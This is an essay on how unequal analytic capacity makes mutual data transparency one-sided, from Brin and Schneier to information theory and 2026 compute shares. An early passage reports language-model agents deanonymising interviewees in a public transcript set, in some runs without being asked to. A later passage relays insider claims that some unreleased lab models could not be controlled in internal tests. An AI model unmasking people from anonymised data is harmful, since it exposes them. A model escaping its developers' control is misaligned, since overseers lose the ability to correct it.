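# Unequal Analytic Capacity When All Parties See the Same Data

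## The claim that equal access to data leaves power unequal

Mutual transparency is an arrangement in which every party can see the same data about every other party. Its defenders say that it keeps power in balance because nobody gains an advantage by watching if everybody can watch. The usual objection is that parties with more analytic capacity, meaning more computing power, better models, more skilled people and more background knowledge, can learn more from the same raw data (records as collected, before any processing or interpretation). The difference in what two parties can learn from the same raw data is the analytic gap. If the gap is wide enough, equal access may let one party understand the other well while the other learns little. The problem arises in arms control, stock markets and criminal courts, and it is relevant to AI because AI now does much of the analysis.

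One small example is a public set of interviews. On December 4, 2025, the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 anonymised interviews with professionals about their use of AI, including 125 with scientists. Someone who only reads the transcripts learns what an unnamed scientist thinks of AI tools. Li (2026), in *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, used off-the-shelf language models with web search to link six of 24 interviews with scientists to specific published works. This revealed the works' authors and, in some cases, which author was interviewed.

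*AgentDoxx* (2026) extended the exercise to all 1,250 transcripts. In one version, the model received an open instruction to identify the speaker. In another, no prompt mentioned identification. The model inferred from a stated occupation what public traces such a person leaves, picked out matching details from the transcript, and searched the web for works that fit. The model named an individual in 61 cases, but results vary between runs, so a name that appears only once is just a candidate.

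Both readers in this example have the same file and access to the same web, but one has a better tool and knows how to use it. Anyone can get the tool, though, and Li stresses that the attack takes little effort, just a few plain-language prompts. The gap here therefore has more to do with know-how than with money.

### Brin's case for reciprocal openness

The best-known defence of mutual transparency is *The Transparent Society* (1998), by David Brin, a science-fiction writer trained as a physicist. Its first chapter, *The Challenge of an Open Society*, describes two imaginary cities of the near future with cameras on every lamp post and hardly any street crime. In one city, only the police receive the pictures, which they scan with image-processing software for offences, or perhaps for dissent. In the other, any citizen can view any camera on a wristwatch screen. A woman walking home can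 check the next corner, and a parent can look for a lost child. Citizens can also watch the police station, including the room where officers monitor the cameras, and an officer arresting a shoplifter follows procedure because she knows that strangers are watching.

Brin's argument for the open city starts from the prediction that cameras and databases are coming whatever legislators do. He argues that laws against them mostly drive them out of sight, where the rich, the police and a technically skilled elite will keep using them. A society can therefore choose who does the surveillance, but not whether it happens. Brin wants citizens to be able to watch people in power too, because those people hate criticism and make their worst mistakes without it. He thinks openness also protects privacy. Diners in a crowded restaurant rarely stare at one another, because the other diners would notice.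 If there were paper screens between the tables, a peeper could poke a hole and look without risk of being caught.

The economist Robin Hanson, whom Brin quotes in the chapter, blames war, failed bargains, lawsuits that go to trial and heavy-handed policing on one side not knowing what the other knows. With symmetric information, Hanson says, people could negotiate changes that left everyone feeling better off. But this remedy requires both sides to know the same things, and the wristwatch screen only lets them look at the same things. Citizens of the open city have "rights equal to those of any billionaire or chief of police", but a right to look does not by itself give them the ability to make sense of ten thousand cameras.

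Brin partly recognizes this. He says the open city would have to settle whether anyone could run pattern-recognition software over a crowd to find one face, and whether people could then run their own search programs to warn the watched about the watchers, but he leaves both questions open. In the allegory, the police of the closed city have image-processing software, while the citizens of the open city mostly watch without it.

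### Schneier's objection and Brin's reply

Ten years later, Bruce Schneier, a cryptographer and security writer, attacked the idea in *The Myth of the "Transparent Society"* (2008), arguing that mutual disclosure preserves a balance of power only between parties who were already balanced. Suppose a police officer stops someone and demands identification. With the name, the officer can search police databases, open a record on the person or add them to a secret terrorist watch list. The person can ask for the officer's identification in return, but gains nothing comparable from it. As a metaphor, Schneier suggests thinking of existing power as the "exponent" in an equation for the value of new information, so that the powerful gain more from each new fact than the weak do.

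Schneier holds that openness is generally good when the law forces it on government, since it narrows the difference in power, but generally bad when it is forced on ordinary people, since it widens that difference. He would point cameras at the police and at the offices where lawmakers meet lobbyists, and he opposes programmes that monitor everybody without a warrant.

Brin, in *In Defense of a Transparent Society*, grants for the sake of argument that the powerful gain more from information, but denies that this is a reason to prefer less of it. He suggests that replacing "information" with "secrets" in Schneier's sentence makes it more frightening, since elites exploit an advantage best when nobody can see them do it. He regards the inequality as an old problem with a known remedy. Societies can divide their elites and set them against each other: unions against management, regulators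 against moguls, trial lawyers against corporations. Citizens can also join organisations that pool their influence and so raise their shared "Schneier exponent". If transparency applied only to the powerful, Brin suspects that elites would be the ones deciding who counts as a dangerous elite.

That last point is a good objection to Schneier's one-way rule, which does need somebody to draw the line. The treatment is less convincing. Rival elites catch an abuse only if one of them has both the skill to detect it and a reason to expose it, and what a police force infers about an ordinary person may interest no rival. The 2008 exchange also contains little evidence that organised citizens can keep up, beyond Brin's observation that judges kept throwing out arrests of people who had recorded the police. Five years later, in *The Battle for Power on the Internet*, Schneier read recent history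 the other way. The internet had at first favoured scattered groups by helping them coordinate, but by 2013 he thought the traditional institutions were winning by a wide margin.

### Combining data, and the "big data divide"

Dan Geer, the chief information security officer of In-Q-Tel, the CIA's venture-capital arm, moved the argument from power towards data. He summarised the dispute between Brin and Schneier in a 2013 speech and returned to it the following February. *We Are All Intelligence Officers Now* (Geer, 2014) says that settling the dispute requires a strong opinion about what data fusion means in practice. In an interview with #MakeTechHuman (2015), Geer defined data fusion as the ability to combine data from separate sources and described a demonstration he had done twice. He picks someone from an audience and asks a mildly embarrassing question, such as how many pairs of unused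 underwear the person has at home. Almost everyone answers. He keeps asking, and people eventually balk because the answers together reveal more than each does alone.

Geer reasoned that if every new item of data compounds the value of the rest in this way, whoever can amass data "bigger by a little will win the field by a lot". He credits the exponent to Schneier, but Schneier's exponent was the power a party already has, while Geer's is the new data. The difference matters because under mutual transparency all parties have the same stock of raw data, at least on paper, so an advantage that rests on a slightly larger stock ought to disappear. Parties can still differ in their ability to combine the data. The interview file shows how valuable that ability can be. The transcripts and the scientists' publications were both open to everyone, and the identifications came from comparing them.

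Geer comes close to saying so himself when he wonders whether citizens struggle "not because facts are hidden but because compound facts are too hard to understand". But he does not think they are helpless, and he points out in the same speech that technology keeps becoming more widely available.

Brin answered the 2013 speech on his blog, this time addressing skill directly. People who could analyse little on their own can pay dues to civil-liberties groups such as the American Civil Liberties Union or the Electronic Frontier Foundation, which can hire first-rate lawyers and technical staff. These groups can also draw on volunteers, foundations, companies, and even parts of government other than the part under scrutiny. Brin also complains that Schneier never backed the exponent with research. That is a fair criticism of these essays, but Brin's own confidence in pooling also lacks measurement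 and rests on a reading of three centuries of history. Brin (2026) extends the idea to machines, imagining that powerful AI systems might deliberately adopt reciprocal accountability because open, competitive societies create so much more. This is a hope about what such systems would choose, and it leaves open how people without them would keep up.

*The Big Data Divide* (Andrejevic, 2014) makes the version of this objection that applies most directly to shared data. The media scholar Mark Andrejevic starts from a proposal by Tim Berners-Lee, the inventor of the web, that people should have access to the data that devices and companies hold on them. Andrejevic replies that one person's data are of little use on their own. An online news service, for example, needs everyone's records because it predicts what a reader will like partly from what people with similar interests like. Even if individuals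 received everyone else's records as well, they would lack the storage and processing power to make sense of them. Andrejevic calls this scenario purely hypothetical, but it closely resembles mutual transparency and gives a reason why mutual transparency might not achieve what Brin wants.

His examples show how people can be unable to discover a finding that concerns them. One analysis of online job applications found that people who applied with a browser they had installed themselves performed better and changed jobs less often than people who used the one that came with the computer. An applicant knows which browser she uses but has no way to guess what an employer can infer from it, because the pattern shows up only across a great many applicants. Even people who notice a pattern may be unable to use it. Republican consultants in the United States discovered in the early 1970s that owners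 of Mercury cars were especially likely to vote Republican, but one later recalled that they had neither the money nor the technology to use the finding.

Andrejevic calls the two sides of this divide sorters and "sortees". He adds in a footnote that the spread of tools will not close it, because there will always be bigger data that only those with the latest technology can use. On this view, the sorters have a positional advantage, which depends on knowing more than others, or knowing it sooner, rather than on how much they know in absolute terms.

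Andrejevic's evidence cannot settle whether the divide would outlast the shared access he imagines, because none of the people he studied had that access. He surveyed 1,106 Australian adults in late 2011, and 73 percent said they needed to know more about how websites collect and use their information. In a follow-up discussion group of seven, several people had written the word "powerless" in their notes. These people were reacting to companies whose databases they could not see.

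### Collection, analysis and the capacity to act

Participants in the debate conflate three inequalities. Parties can be unequal in collection, where one has records the other lacks; in analysis, which is the analytic gap; and in their capacity to act on a finding, such as by arrest, sanction, trade or attack.

Schneier's example of the police officer mixes analysis with the capacity to act. Searching databases for a name is analysis, though it also depends on collection, since the public has no access to police databases. Opening a record and adding a name to a watch list are acts. If the databases were open and the citizen had the same search software, the citizen could learn as much about the officer as the officer could about the citizen, but still could not put the officer on a watch list. The example works just as well without an analytic gap, so it is poor evidence that such a gap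 does harm.

A second example in the same column is closer to unequal analytic capacity. Schneier remarks that when a doctor tells a patient to undress, it makes no sense for the patient to answer "You first, doc." One reason is that a doctor can interpret what a body shows and most patients cannot, which would still be true if both undressed. But the patient came to benefit from that skill. An analytic gap can be very wide without giving the stronger party power over the weaker one, at least where the stronger party has a duty to act in the weaker party's interest.

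Schneier's example for collection is Erik Crespo, a 17-year-old whom New York police arrested in 2005 over a shooting. Crespo secretly recorded his interrogation on an MP3 player, and the detective denied under oath that any questioning had taken place. After the defence produced the recording, prosecutors offered Crespo seven years instead of 15, and the detective faced perjury charges. Having the recording was enough, because anyone who could hear it could understand it.

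The three are harder to separate outside the thought experiments. *Tom Slee on open data* (2015), a blog post that quotes the writer Tom Slee, describes the digitisation of land records in the Indian state of Tamil Nadu. Property developers with the skills to exploit the records lobbied for their release, then used their advantages to displace smaller firms that had relied on knowing local histories and people. The smaller firms lost their business because of this analytic gap. Dalits, the people at the bottom of the caste order, lost their land claims for a different reason. The state government made the digitised records the only evidence that courts would admit, and the Dalits' claims rested on older and less precise documents, so better software would not have helped them.

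The six cases below concern unequal ability to analyze data. They range from nuclear test monitoring to the records that states and citizens keep on each other. In each case, the parties see the same or nearly the same raw data, so most of any difference in what they learn must come from what they can do with it.

### What would count as one-sided surveillance

One-sided surveillance in practice means that access is equal on paper but one party learns much more about the others than they learn about it. "Much more" must be specific enough to rule some cases out. A reasonable test is whether the stronger party regularly reaches findings about the others that they could not reach about it, from the same data and in time to use them. If the stronger party relies mainly on its own secret records, the case is ordinary secrecy and has no bearing on whether openness works.

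A case therefore fails the test if the weaker parties reach equivalent findings more slowly but still in time, or if someone with better equipment publishes the findings for them. It also fails if the stronger party's extra findings are about something other than the parties who share the data. The definition does not require harm. A party may do nothing with what it learns about the others, or, like the doctor, use it to help them.

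Four questions apply to every case:

1. Who sees the data? Equal access on paper can hide delays, fees, awkward formats and missing records, and any of these would make an inequality in collection look like one in analysis.
2. How much more does the stronger analyst extract? A count of findings that one side made and the other missed is worth more here than a comparison of budgets or computers.
3. Does that become power over the others? The finding has to change what the stronger party can do to them, and it has to be the finding that does so, since a police force can arrest people whether or not it reads data well.
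4. What has narrowed the gap? Any rule, institution or technique that reduces the analytic gap, or its effect on power, counts as an offset. Brin's dues-paying organisations with their hired experts are one candidate, and the cheap tools that Li used on the interview file may be another, depending on who picks them up first.

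## How the same data can tell one party more than another

The standard measure of how much one thing reveals about another is mutual information, which the mathematician Claude Shannon introduced in 1948. It starts from entropy, the average uncertainty about an outcome, counted in bits. A fair coin toss has one bit of entropy. The mutual information between some data X and an unknown outcome Y is the entropy of Y minus the entropy that remains for someone who has seen X:

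I(X; Y) = H(Y) − H(Y | X)

The formula for mutual information implicitly assumes an observer who can carry out any calculation, however long. Two parties with the same file therefore have the same mutual information with whatever they want to know, even if one is better able to analyze it. *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (Xu, Zhao et al., 2020) gives the example of encrypted messages intercepted from an opponent. The messages have high mutual information with the opponent's plans because someone with unlimited computing power could decrypt them, but someone who can't decrypt them learns almost nothing about the plans.

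The data processing inequality makes the mismatch worse. This theorem states that no calculation on X can increase the mutual information between X and Y. That is useful to an engineer designing a communication channel, but it doesn't account for what an intelligence analyst learns by doing calculations on data.

### Usable information

Xu and colleagues replace the unlimited observer with one limited to a fixed set of predictors, which they call V. A predictor takes the data and returns a probability for each possible value of Y. V might contain every linear model, or every neural network below a certain size. The penalty for a prediction is minus the base-2 logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual outcome. The penalty is zero if that probability was one, one bit if it was one half, and two bits if it was one quarter.

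Hᵥ(Y | X) is the lowest average penalty that any predictor in V can reach when it has X, and Hᵥ(Y) is the lowest it can reach without X. The usable information from X about Y is the difference:

Iᵥ(X → Y) = Hᵥ(Y) − Hᵥ(Y | X)

V-information is the lowest uncertainty about Y that an observer can achieve without the data X, minus the lowest they can achieve with it, using only predictors in V, the set they can run. If V contains every possible function, V-information equals Shannon's mutual information. If X and Y are independent, it is zero for every observer, regardless of computing power.

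Calculation, such as decryption, can increase usable information. A text and its encrypted version have the same mutual information with anything a reader might want to predict, but a reader of ordinary language can use only the unencrypted text. Usable information also depends on which variable is being predicted from the other. Modern cryptography relies on functions that are easy to compute but, as far as anyone knows, very hard to reverse, so the input can be highly informative about the output while the output is nearly useless for recovering the input.

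### Two coins

Suppose two observers both see the results of two fair coin tosses, with heads written as 1 and tails as 0. Y is the exclusive-or of the two results, which is 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. Before looking, neither observer can do better than a 50 percent forecast, so both start with one bit of uncertainty about Y. The first observer can compute exclusive-or, so she has no uncertainty left after looking, and her usable information is 1 − 0 = 1 bit.

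The second observer has only logistic regression, a linear method. It multiplies the coins' values by weights a and b, adds a constant c, and turns the total into a probability that the coins differ. The two matching results, tails-tails and heads-heads, get totals of c and c + a + b. The two differing results get c + a and c + b. Each pair adds up to 2c + a + b, so the average total is the same for matching and differing coins, whatever weights he picks. He can't raise his forecast for one group without raising it for the other, and a confident miss raises the logarithmic penalty more than a confident hit lowers it. He does best by setting a, b and c to zero and forecasting 50 percent every time. That leaves him with one bit of uncertainty, so his usable information is 1 − 1 = 0 bits.

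One extra column in the file, containing the product of the two coins, would help him, while a million more tosses would not. Exclusive-or equals the first coin plus the second minus twice their product. That formula is linear in the three columns, so he could then get the full bit with the tool he already had. A party with better tools could compute the column once and publish it. Almudévar and Ortega (2026) explain in *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information* that, more generally, when data encode an answer in a highly nonlinear form, the total information may be high while the part that linear predictors can use is low.

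Background knowledge has a similar effect. Suppose the shared file contains only the second coin's result. Most readers learn nothing useful from it, but someone who saw the first coin land can gain a full bit of information by combining the two results, which is the simplest form of Geer's data fusion.

Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, measured usable information in over six million product listings on Etsy, an online marketplace where people and AI agents read the same text. They had one language model make selection decisions about listings, then trained two versions of another model to predict those decisions, one with the listing text and one without it. They measured machine-usable information as the difference in predictive performance between the two versions, in bits. After the release of ChatGPT, this measure rose by 0.143 bits in new listings, over 40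 percent of the largest rise possible, while a study with human readers found little or no change. The result shows that a gap in usable information can widen unnoticed even when everyone's access stays the same. It doesn't show that anyone gained power from the gap, because the bits concern what an AI agent will decide about a listing, not any secret about the seller.

### Which data separate strong analysts from weak ones

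Usable information is defined relative to a question, Y. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure that doesn't require one. It looks for the program that gives the shortest total description of a dataset within a fixed computing budget, counting both the program's length and the extra information needed to specify whatever the program fails to predict. The length of the best program is the data's "epiplexity", the amount of structure that an observer with that budget can extract. The unpredicted remainder is noise to that observer, even if an observer with more computing power could find structure in it. As the budget grows, the structure typically grows and the apparent noise shrinks, although the paper includes a counterexample.

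An experiment by Finzi and colleagues is a good guide to where analytic gaps should appear. It uses cellular automata, which are rows of on/off cells. A fixed rule updates each cell based only on its own state and the states of its two neighbours. The researchers ran three such rules for 48 steps on rows of 64 cells and trained language models to predict the final row from the first. Under rule 15, which produces simple repeating patterns, the models learned nearly everything right away, and more computing didn't help. Under rule 30, which produces apparent chaos, they made no progress. The models kept improving with more computing only under rule 54, which mixes order and disorder.

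The three rules are almost equally short to write down. But a stronger analyst and a weaker one would learn the same amount from the first two, because both understand everything on rule 15 and neither understands anything on rule 30. Comparing the parties' analytic capacity is therefore a poor way to judge how much more the stronger one learns, which depends a lot on whether extra effort helps in understanding the data.

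Rule 30 also shows how much know-how can matter. Anyone who has the rule can run it forward 48 steps on a laptop, so the models did not fail for lack of data. *Financial Epiplexity* (2026) makes a related point about simulated market crises. A model given only the simulated prices has to learn the mechanism from them, but a model also given the simulator's code may have little left to learn.

The format of the data can also favour parties with more computing power. Finzi and colleagues trained models on a large collection of chess games in two versions. One gave the moves and then the final position, while the other gave the position first, so that the model had to work out how the players might have reached it. The second version was harder to predict, and the models extracted more structure from it, but at small computing budgets the difference between the versions disappeared. Small models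 probably learned only surface statistics, which the two versions share.

### Does more data favour the stronger party?

Schneier suggested thinking of existing power as the exponent on new information. If the weaker party has an exponent of 1 and the stronger an exponent of 2, then 10 units of shared data are worth 10 to the weaker party and 10² = 100 to the stronger. Doubling the shared data to 20 units raises those values to 20 and 20² = 400. Both parties gain, but the weaker gains 10 and the stronger gains 300, and the data are now worth 20 times as much to the stronger party, up from 10 times. If information worked this way, every increase in openness would make the parties more unequal.

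One reason to expect an exponent near 2 in some cases is that the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of records. Ten records make 45 pairs, and 20 make 190. Doubling the records gives an analyst who can only read them one at a time twice as much to read, while an analyst who can compare every record with every other has about four times as many comparisons to make. Where the interesting facts lie in the links between records, as in the two-coin example, the second analyst's advantage may well grow as records are added.

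However, most pairs of records have nothing to do with each other, so most comparisons produce no finding. Usable information about a question also can never exceed the observer's initial uncertainty, so once a party knows whether the coins match, more data about those coins are worth nothing to it. The value of data can keep accelerating only if new data keep raising new questions worth as much as the old ones.

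The best measurements of how gains from the same data level off come from language models, because developers are running short of fresh text and want to know how far extra computing can replace it. This is very close to asking what a richer analyst can get from the same data. According to *Rethinking Pre-pretraining* (2026), earlier work found that up to four passes over the same text are nearly as good as new text, after which the gains fall quickly. In *Pre-training under infinite compute*, Kim, Kotha and colleagues (2025) used a fixed set of 200 million tokens (words or pieces of words). Making more passes or training bigger models eventually made predictions worse, because the models overfitted. They estimated that, with much stronger safeguards against overfitting and several models averaged together, unlimited computing would match what the ordinary method could do with 5.17 times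 as much data.

A fivefold data advantage is large, but it is a fixed multiple. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis, 2026) found the same flattening in models of 14 million to 600 million parameters trained on repeated or paraphrased text. The extra value of reused text approached a limit as the amount grew, and larger models reached a lower limit sooner. Fresh text also helps less as it accumulates. In the paper's fitted formula, each doubling of it removes about 26 percent of the part of the error that depends on data, which leaves less for the next doubling to remove.

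This evidence counts against a general exponent, but it has limits. The models were small by current standards, and the figure of 5.17 is an extrapolation. More importantly, the studies measure average error over all text, which can level off while rare, valuable findings keep arriving. In the extreme case, an encrypted archive is worth almost nothing to a party that has nearly found the key, but a great deal once the party finds it. So the exponent seems to describe some stretches of some problems reasonably well, such as matching records across files, but it seems to describe information in general poorly.

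The result from Kim and colleagues is also partly good news for weaker parties. They compressed a group of eight models into a single model one-eighth the group's size and kept 83 percent of the benefit of averaging. Someone with enough computing power still has to do the original analysis and be willing to share it, but others can then get most of the benefit with much less computing power.

### Absolute and positional advantage

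Whether a gap in analysis matters depends a lot on what the parties are trying to do. For example, two monitors might watch the same data stream for a violation that stays in place until somebody spots it. At each look, the stronger monitor has a 0.5 chance of spotting it and the weaker one has a 0.1 chance, and their looks are independent.

After 20 looks, the stronger monitor's chance of having missed the violation is 0.5²⁰, about one in a million. The weaker monitor's chance is 0.9²⁰, about 12 percent, and it falls below 2 percent after 40 looks. If all that matters is that each monitor eventually finds the violation, the stronger monitor's fivefold advantage on each look has nearly disappeared by then.

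Now suppose that only the first monitor to find it gains anything. On each look, the chance that the stronger monitor succeeds and the weaker one fails is 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. The chance that both fail and the contest continues is also 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45. Over all looks, the stronger monitor's chance of being strictly first is therefore 0.45 / (1 − 0.45), or about 82 percent. The weaker one is strictly first about 9 percent of the time, they tie in the remaining 9 percent, and waiting longer does not change these odds.

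The first contest is about absolute advantage, meaning how much a party knows, and the second is about positional advantage, meaning how much it knows relative to others. Help for the weaker party affects the two differently. If its chance of finding the violation on each look doubles to 0.2, it has a 99 percent chance of finding it within 20 looks, but the stronger monitor still finds it strictly first two times in three. Watching for a nuclear test with seismometers is mostly a contest of the first kind, since a state that confirms the explosion a day late still knows about it. Trading on a company announcement is mostly of the second kind, which the economists Kim and Verrecchia have modelled with traders who differ in how well they can read the same news.

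The weaker monitor catches up largely because the looks are independent and each one gives it a modest chance. The linear observer of the two coins has no chance at any look, so he would still know nothing after a thousand. If the weaker party lacks a method altogether, rather than being slow or unreliable with it, waiting doesn't help even when there is no race.

### Finding and checking

Weaker parties often don't need to find things themselves, because checking a finding can be far cheaper than making it. Take the number 8051, which is the product of two primes. Someone who tries to divide it by 2, 3, 5 and so on through the primes succeeds at the 23rd attempt, with 83. Someone who hears the answer needs a single multiplication, 83 × 97 = 8051, to be sure of it. (There is a shortcut for those who spot it: 8051 is 90² − 7², which equals (90 − 7) × (90 + 7). Background knowledge can replace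 a lot of computing.)

As numbers get longer, finding their factors becomes far harder than checking them. *Computational Complexity and Information Asymmetry in Financial Products* (Arora, Barak and colleagues, 2012) notes that anyone who can multiply can make a 1,000-digit number whose factors nobody else could find in any plausible time. If the maker reveals the factors, anyone with a computer can confirm them at once.

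When a result is easy to check, a weaker party can accept it without trusting whoever found it. A small state could test a large state's accusation against a third state, and a group of citizens could leave the search to an organisation they dislike. One capable finder is enough for everybody if it publishes. In a positional contest, however, the finder has a strong reason to use the result before publishing it, so easy checking helps the weaker party much more with absolute advantage than with positional advantage.

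AI has recently made it much less work to produce results that others can check by machine. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a proof that solutions to the equations of fluid flow can break down, both as an ordinary paper and in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can verify every step. According to company figures quoted by Willison (2026) in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, OpenAI's AI agents took about 88 hours to find the proof and 17 more to translate it into Lean and verify it. Cook (2026), in *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about*, compares this with a 2005 rule of thumb that specialists needed about 40 hours to translate one page of an undergraduate textbook. Assuming that research is 20 times harder, he estimates that translating the 166-page paper would once have taken 132,800 hours of human work.

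Readers still have to check that the machine verified the right claim. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a mathematicians' blog about Lean, advises running some tests first when an AI wrote the code. The Mastodon user theHigherGeometer (2026) quotes a passage from it about 290 theorems that OpenAI released with Lean code in October 2026. For about 38 of them, the code did not state the paper's main theorem. One paper announces a proof of a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its Lean code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, but a reader who saw the word "Lean" and looked no further would have misunderstood what the computer had verified.

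Some true claims have no short proof, and the usual example is a claim that something is absent. Arora and colleagues modeled a market in which every buyer can see exactly which assets are in each financial product. A seller creates a large number of these products from many classes of assets. Some classes are "lemons" that will always default, and only the seller knows which. The seller puts slightly too many lemons into some of the products, which makes those products much likelier to fail.

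A buyer with unlimited computing power could catch this without knowing which classes are lemons, by checking whether any possible set of lemon classes turns up too often in some group of products. But if 20 of 100 classes are lemons, there are about 5 × 10²⁰ possible sets, which would take roughly 17,000 years to check at a billion sets a second. Computer scientists believe that the general problem has no fast solution, so the party that arranged the data has an advantage over even the best investment banks.

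Anyone who happened to find the rigged products could give a short proof by listing them and the lemons inside. An honest seller has nothing similar to show, because there is believed to be no simple way to prove that a portfolio is clean. The seller can sometimes avoid the problem in advance, and the paper describes products that are tamper-proof in its simplest setting. The same difficulty arises with treaties and laws, where one photograph may prove a violation but no single document proves compliance.

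Statistical judgements are the other hard case, and they matter more for surveillance because most inferences about people are of this kind. Physics has unusually strict standards for them. Grosso, Mikuni and Heinrich (2026), in *Are We Ready for AI-Driven Discovery?*, explain that a new particle shows up as a significant deviation from what existing theory predicts, not as one unmistakable event. A thorough analysis may need between one and ten billion simulated collisions, at one to ten seconds each, or about 32 to 3,200 years on a single processor. A sceptic who wants to check the result has to repeat much of the work instead of just multiplying two numbers, and she also has to rule out that the software was responding to a quirk of the detector. The job applicant in Andrejevic's browser example is worse off because she lacks the records to repeat any of the work.

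A party can sometimes check a statistical claim with much less data than it would need to learn the result from scratch. *On the Power of Interactive Proofs for Learning* (2024) describes problems where this is possible if the checker can question the party that did the learning. But *Interactive proofs for verifying (quantum) learning and testing* (2024) proves that for some tasks of telling one specific case apart from many alternatives, a weak checker needs as many queries with help from a powerful party as it would need alone.

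## Who has the computing power and the models in 2026

The United States has most of the world's AI computing power. *Geopolitics of AI*, a running collection of estimates from the research group Epoch AI, puts the American share since 2022 at 72 percent. China has about 10 percent, including chips it makes itself, which leaves about 18 percent for everyone else. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025) gives similar shares for the performance of large installations in early 2025, with 75 percent in the United States and 15 percent in China.

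In *AI Chip Owners*, Epoch AI measures computing power in H100-equivalents, which it calculates by dividing a chip's peak number of 8-bit operations by that of Nvidia's H100. China's total is uncertain because smugglers evade American export controls. Epoch AI estimates that smugglers brought in 660,000 H100-equivalents through 2025, roughly a third of China's total, but the figure could be as low as 290,000 or as high as 1.6 million.

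According to Epoch AI, Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle owned 71 percent of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, up from 63 percent in early 2024. But they rent much of it out, and OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of what they use. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI was using about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta's AI laboratory 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. According to another Epoch AI estimate, these five developers together probably had less than half of the world total.

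Because so much computing capacity is for rent, a party that owns no chips can still buy a lot of analysis if it has the money and a provider will serve it.

Cottier and Bye (2026), in *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, compared one of China's largest AI data centres with the largest in the world. They bought satellite images of Huawei's site at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, and estimated from the cooling equipment how much power the computers could draw. They then used Huawei's chip sales to infer that the site was running about 105,000 Ascend 910C chips, each worth about 0.76 of an H100, and 8,000 older ones. That comes to 81,000 H100-equivalents, about 7 percent of the capacity of SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee, with a plausible range of 36,000 to 141,000, or about 3 to 12 percent. Few people could estimate a chip count from such images, although anyone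 can buy them.

Comparing single sites probably overstates the national gap. Colossus 2 has 14 times the capacity of Horinger, but the United States has only about seven times the capacity of China. A very large site helps most with training a single large model. Reading a large archive is easy to split between sites, so the national total matters more for that purpose.

China is unlikely to catch up in hardware soon. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026) projects that the Horinger site will reach 141,000 H100-equivalents in early 2028, while Epoch AI's *AI chips* reports that the computing power of AI chips sold worldwide each quarter grows about 2.5-fold a year. Huawei is also short of the fast memory that AI chips need. Epoch AI estimates that in 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much of this memory as Huawei and will get nine times as much computing from each gigabyte, which would give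 Nvidia about 100 times Huawei's output.

### How far open-weight models trail

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters are public, so anyone with enough hardware can run it. Closed models are available only through their developers or the developers' partners. Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measured how many days open models lag behind closed ones by finding when a publicly available closed model first reached each open model's score on a common index. On December 3, 2026, the best open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, was 93 days behind. The best American one, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi's lag was 64 days when its weights came out a month earlier, because the best open model's lag grows by a day each day until a better one replaces it.

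Other measures give longer lags. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months on its own index for January to May 2026, similar to the difference in ability between OpenAI's GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* reports a lag of six to seven months on cybersecurity. *How far behind are open models?*, a comparison on 17 tests, found a lag of four to six months on tests whose questions are public but eight to ten months on private ones, probably because developers can tune a model, deliberately or not, to questions they have seen. An unfamiliar archive is more like a private test, so the longer lag may be the better guide to how well an open model would analyse one.

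A police force and a civil-liberties group can both pay for the best closed model on the market. The lag holds back only parties that a provider refuses to serve, that can't send confidential files to an outside company, or that can't afford the price. Open weights help with the first two problems, but the best open models need expensive machines. Ergo has about 1.1 trillion parameters, which would fill over a terabyte of memory at one byte each. Smaller models take longer to catch up. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* includes a finding from August 2025 that models able to run on a consumer graphics card match the frontier within a year.

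### Models that the laboratories keep to themselves

All these lags are measured from the date a closed model became public, and Raschka notes that laboratories may have reached the same scores earlier in private. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe to release* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources to report on the two companies' internal models. According to the summary in *Anthropic and OpenAI Staff Question…* (Faisal, 2026), the sources described systems far more capable than anything either company had released, some of which could not be controlled even in internal tests.

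These accounts come from unnamed insiders, who give no figure for the lead in months. Any such lead adds to the time open models take to catch up. For example, if a laboratory uses a model internally for six months before releasing it, and open models take another four months to match it, the laboratory has had ten months' use of it before anyone can download an equally capable one.

Staff at both companies are debating whether to keep future frontier models internal, offer narrower products to a limited set of outside users, or stop training stronger models. Developers have already restricted access to some models that are good at finding software flaws. If they kept whole generations of models internal, even a rich government or a bank might be unable to buy access to the best models for analysis. To the extent that open-weight developers train on the outputs of closed models, they might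 also fall further behind, because they could not query the internal ones.

### Spending more computation on one question

A party with more computing power can also get better answers from the same model. OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents in parallel for 88 hours to produce its Navier–Stokes proof. That is about 880,000 agent-hours, or about 100 years of work for one agent. If the work could be divided perfectly, someone with 100 agents would need about a year to do what OpenAI did in under four days.

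Part of the benefit comes from repeated attempts. Suppose that each attempt at a problem has one chance in 1,000 of succeeding, independently of the others. The chance of at least one success in n attempts is

1 − 0.999ⁿ

If each independent attempt has a 1 in 1,000 chance of success, the chance of at least one success is about 10 percent for 100 attempts, 63 percent for 1,000 and over 99.99 percent for 10,000. Real agents running the same model tend to make the same mistakes, which lowers these figures, but they can also build on one another's partial results, which raises them.

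Repeated attempts are most useful when someone can tell which one succeeded. A computer could check the Navier–Stokes proof, so one good attempt among thousands of bad ones was enough. But ten thousand guesses at an anonymous interviewee's name only give a list of candidates unless another fact confirms one of them.

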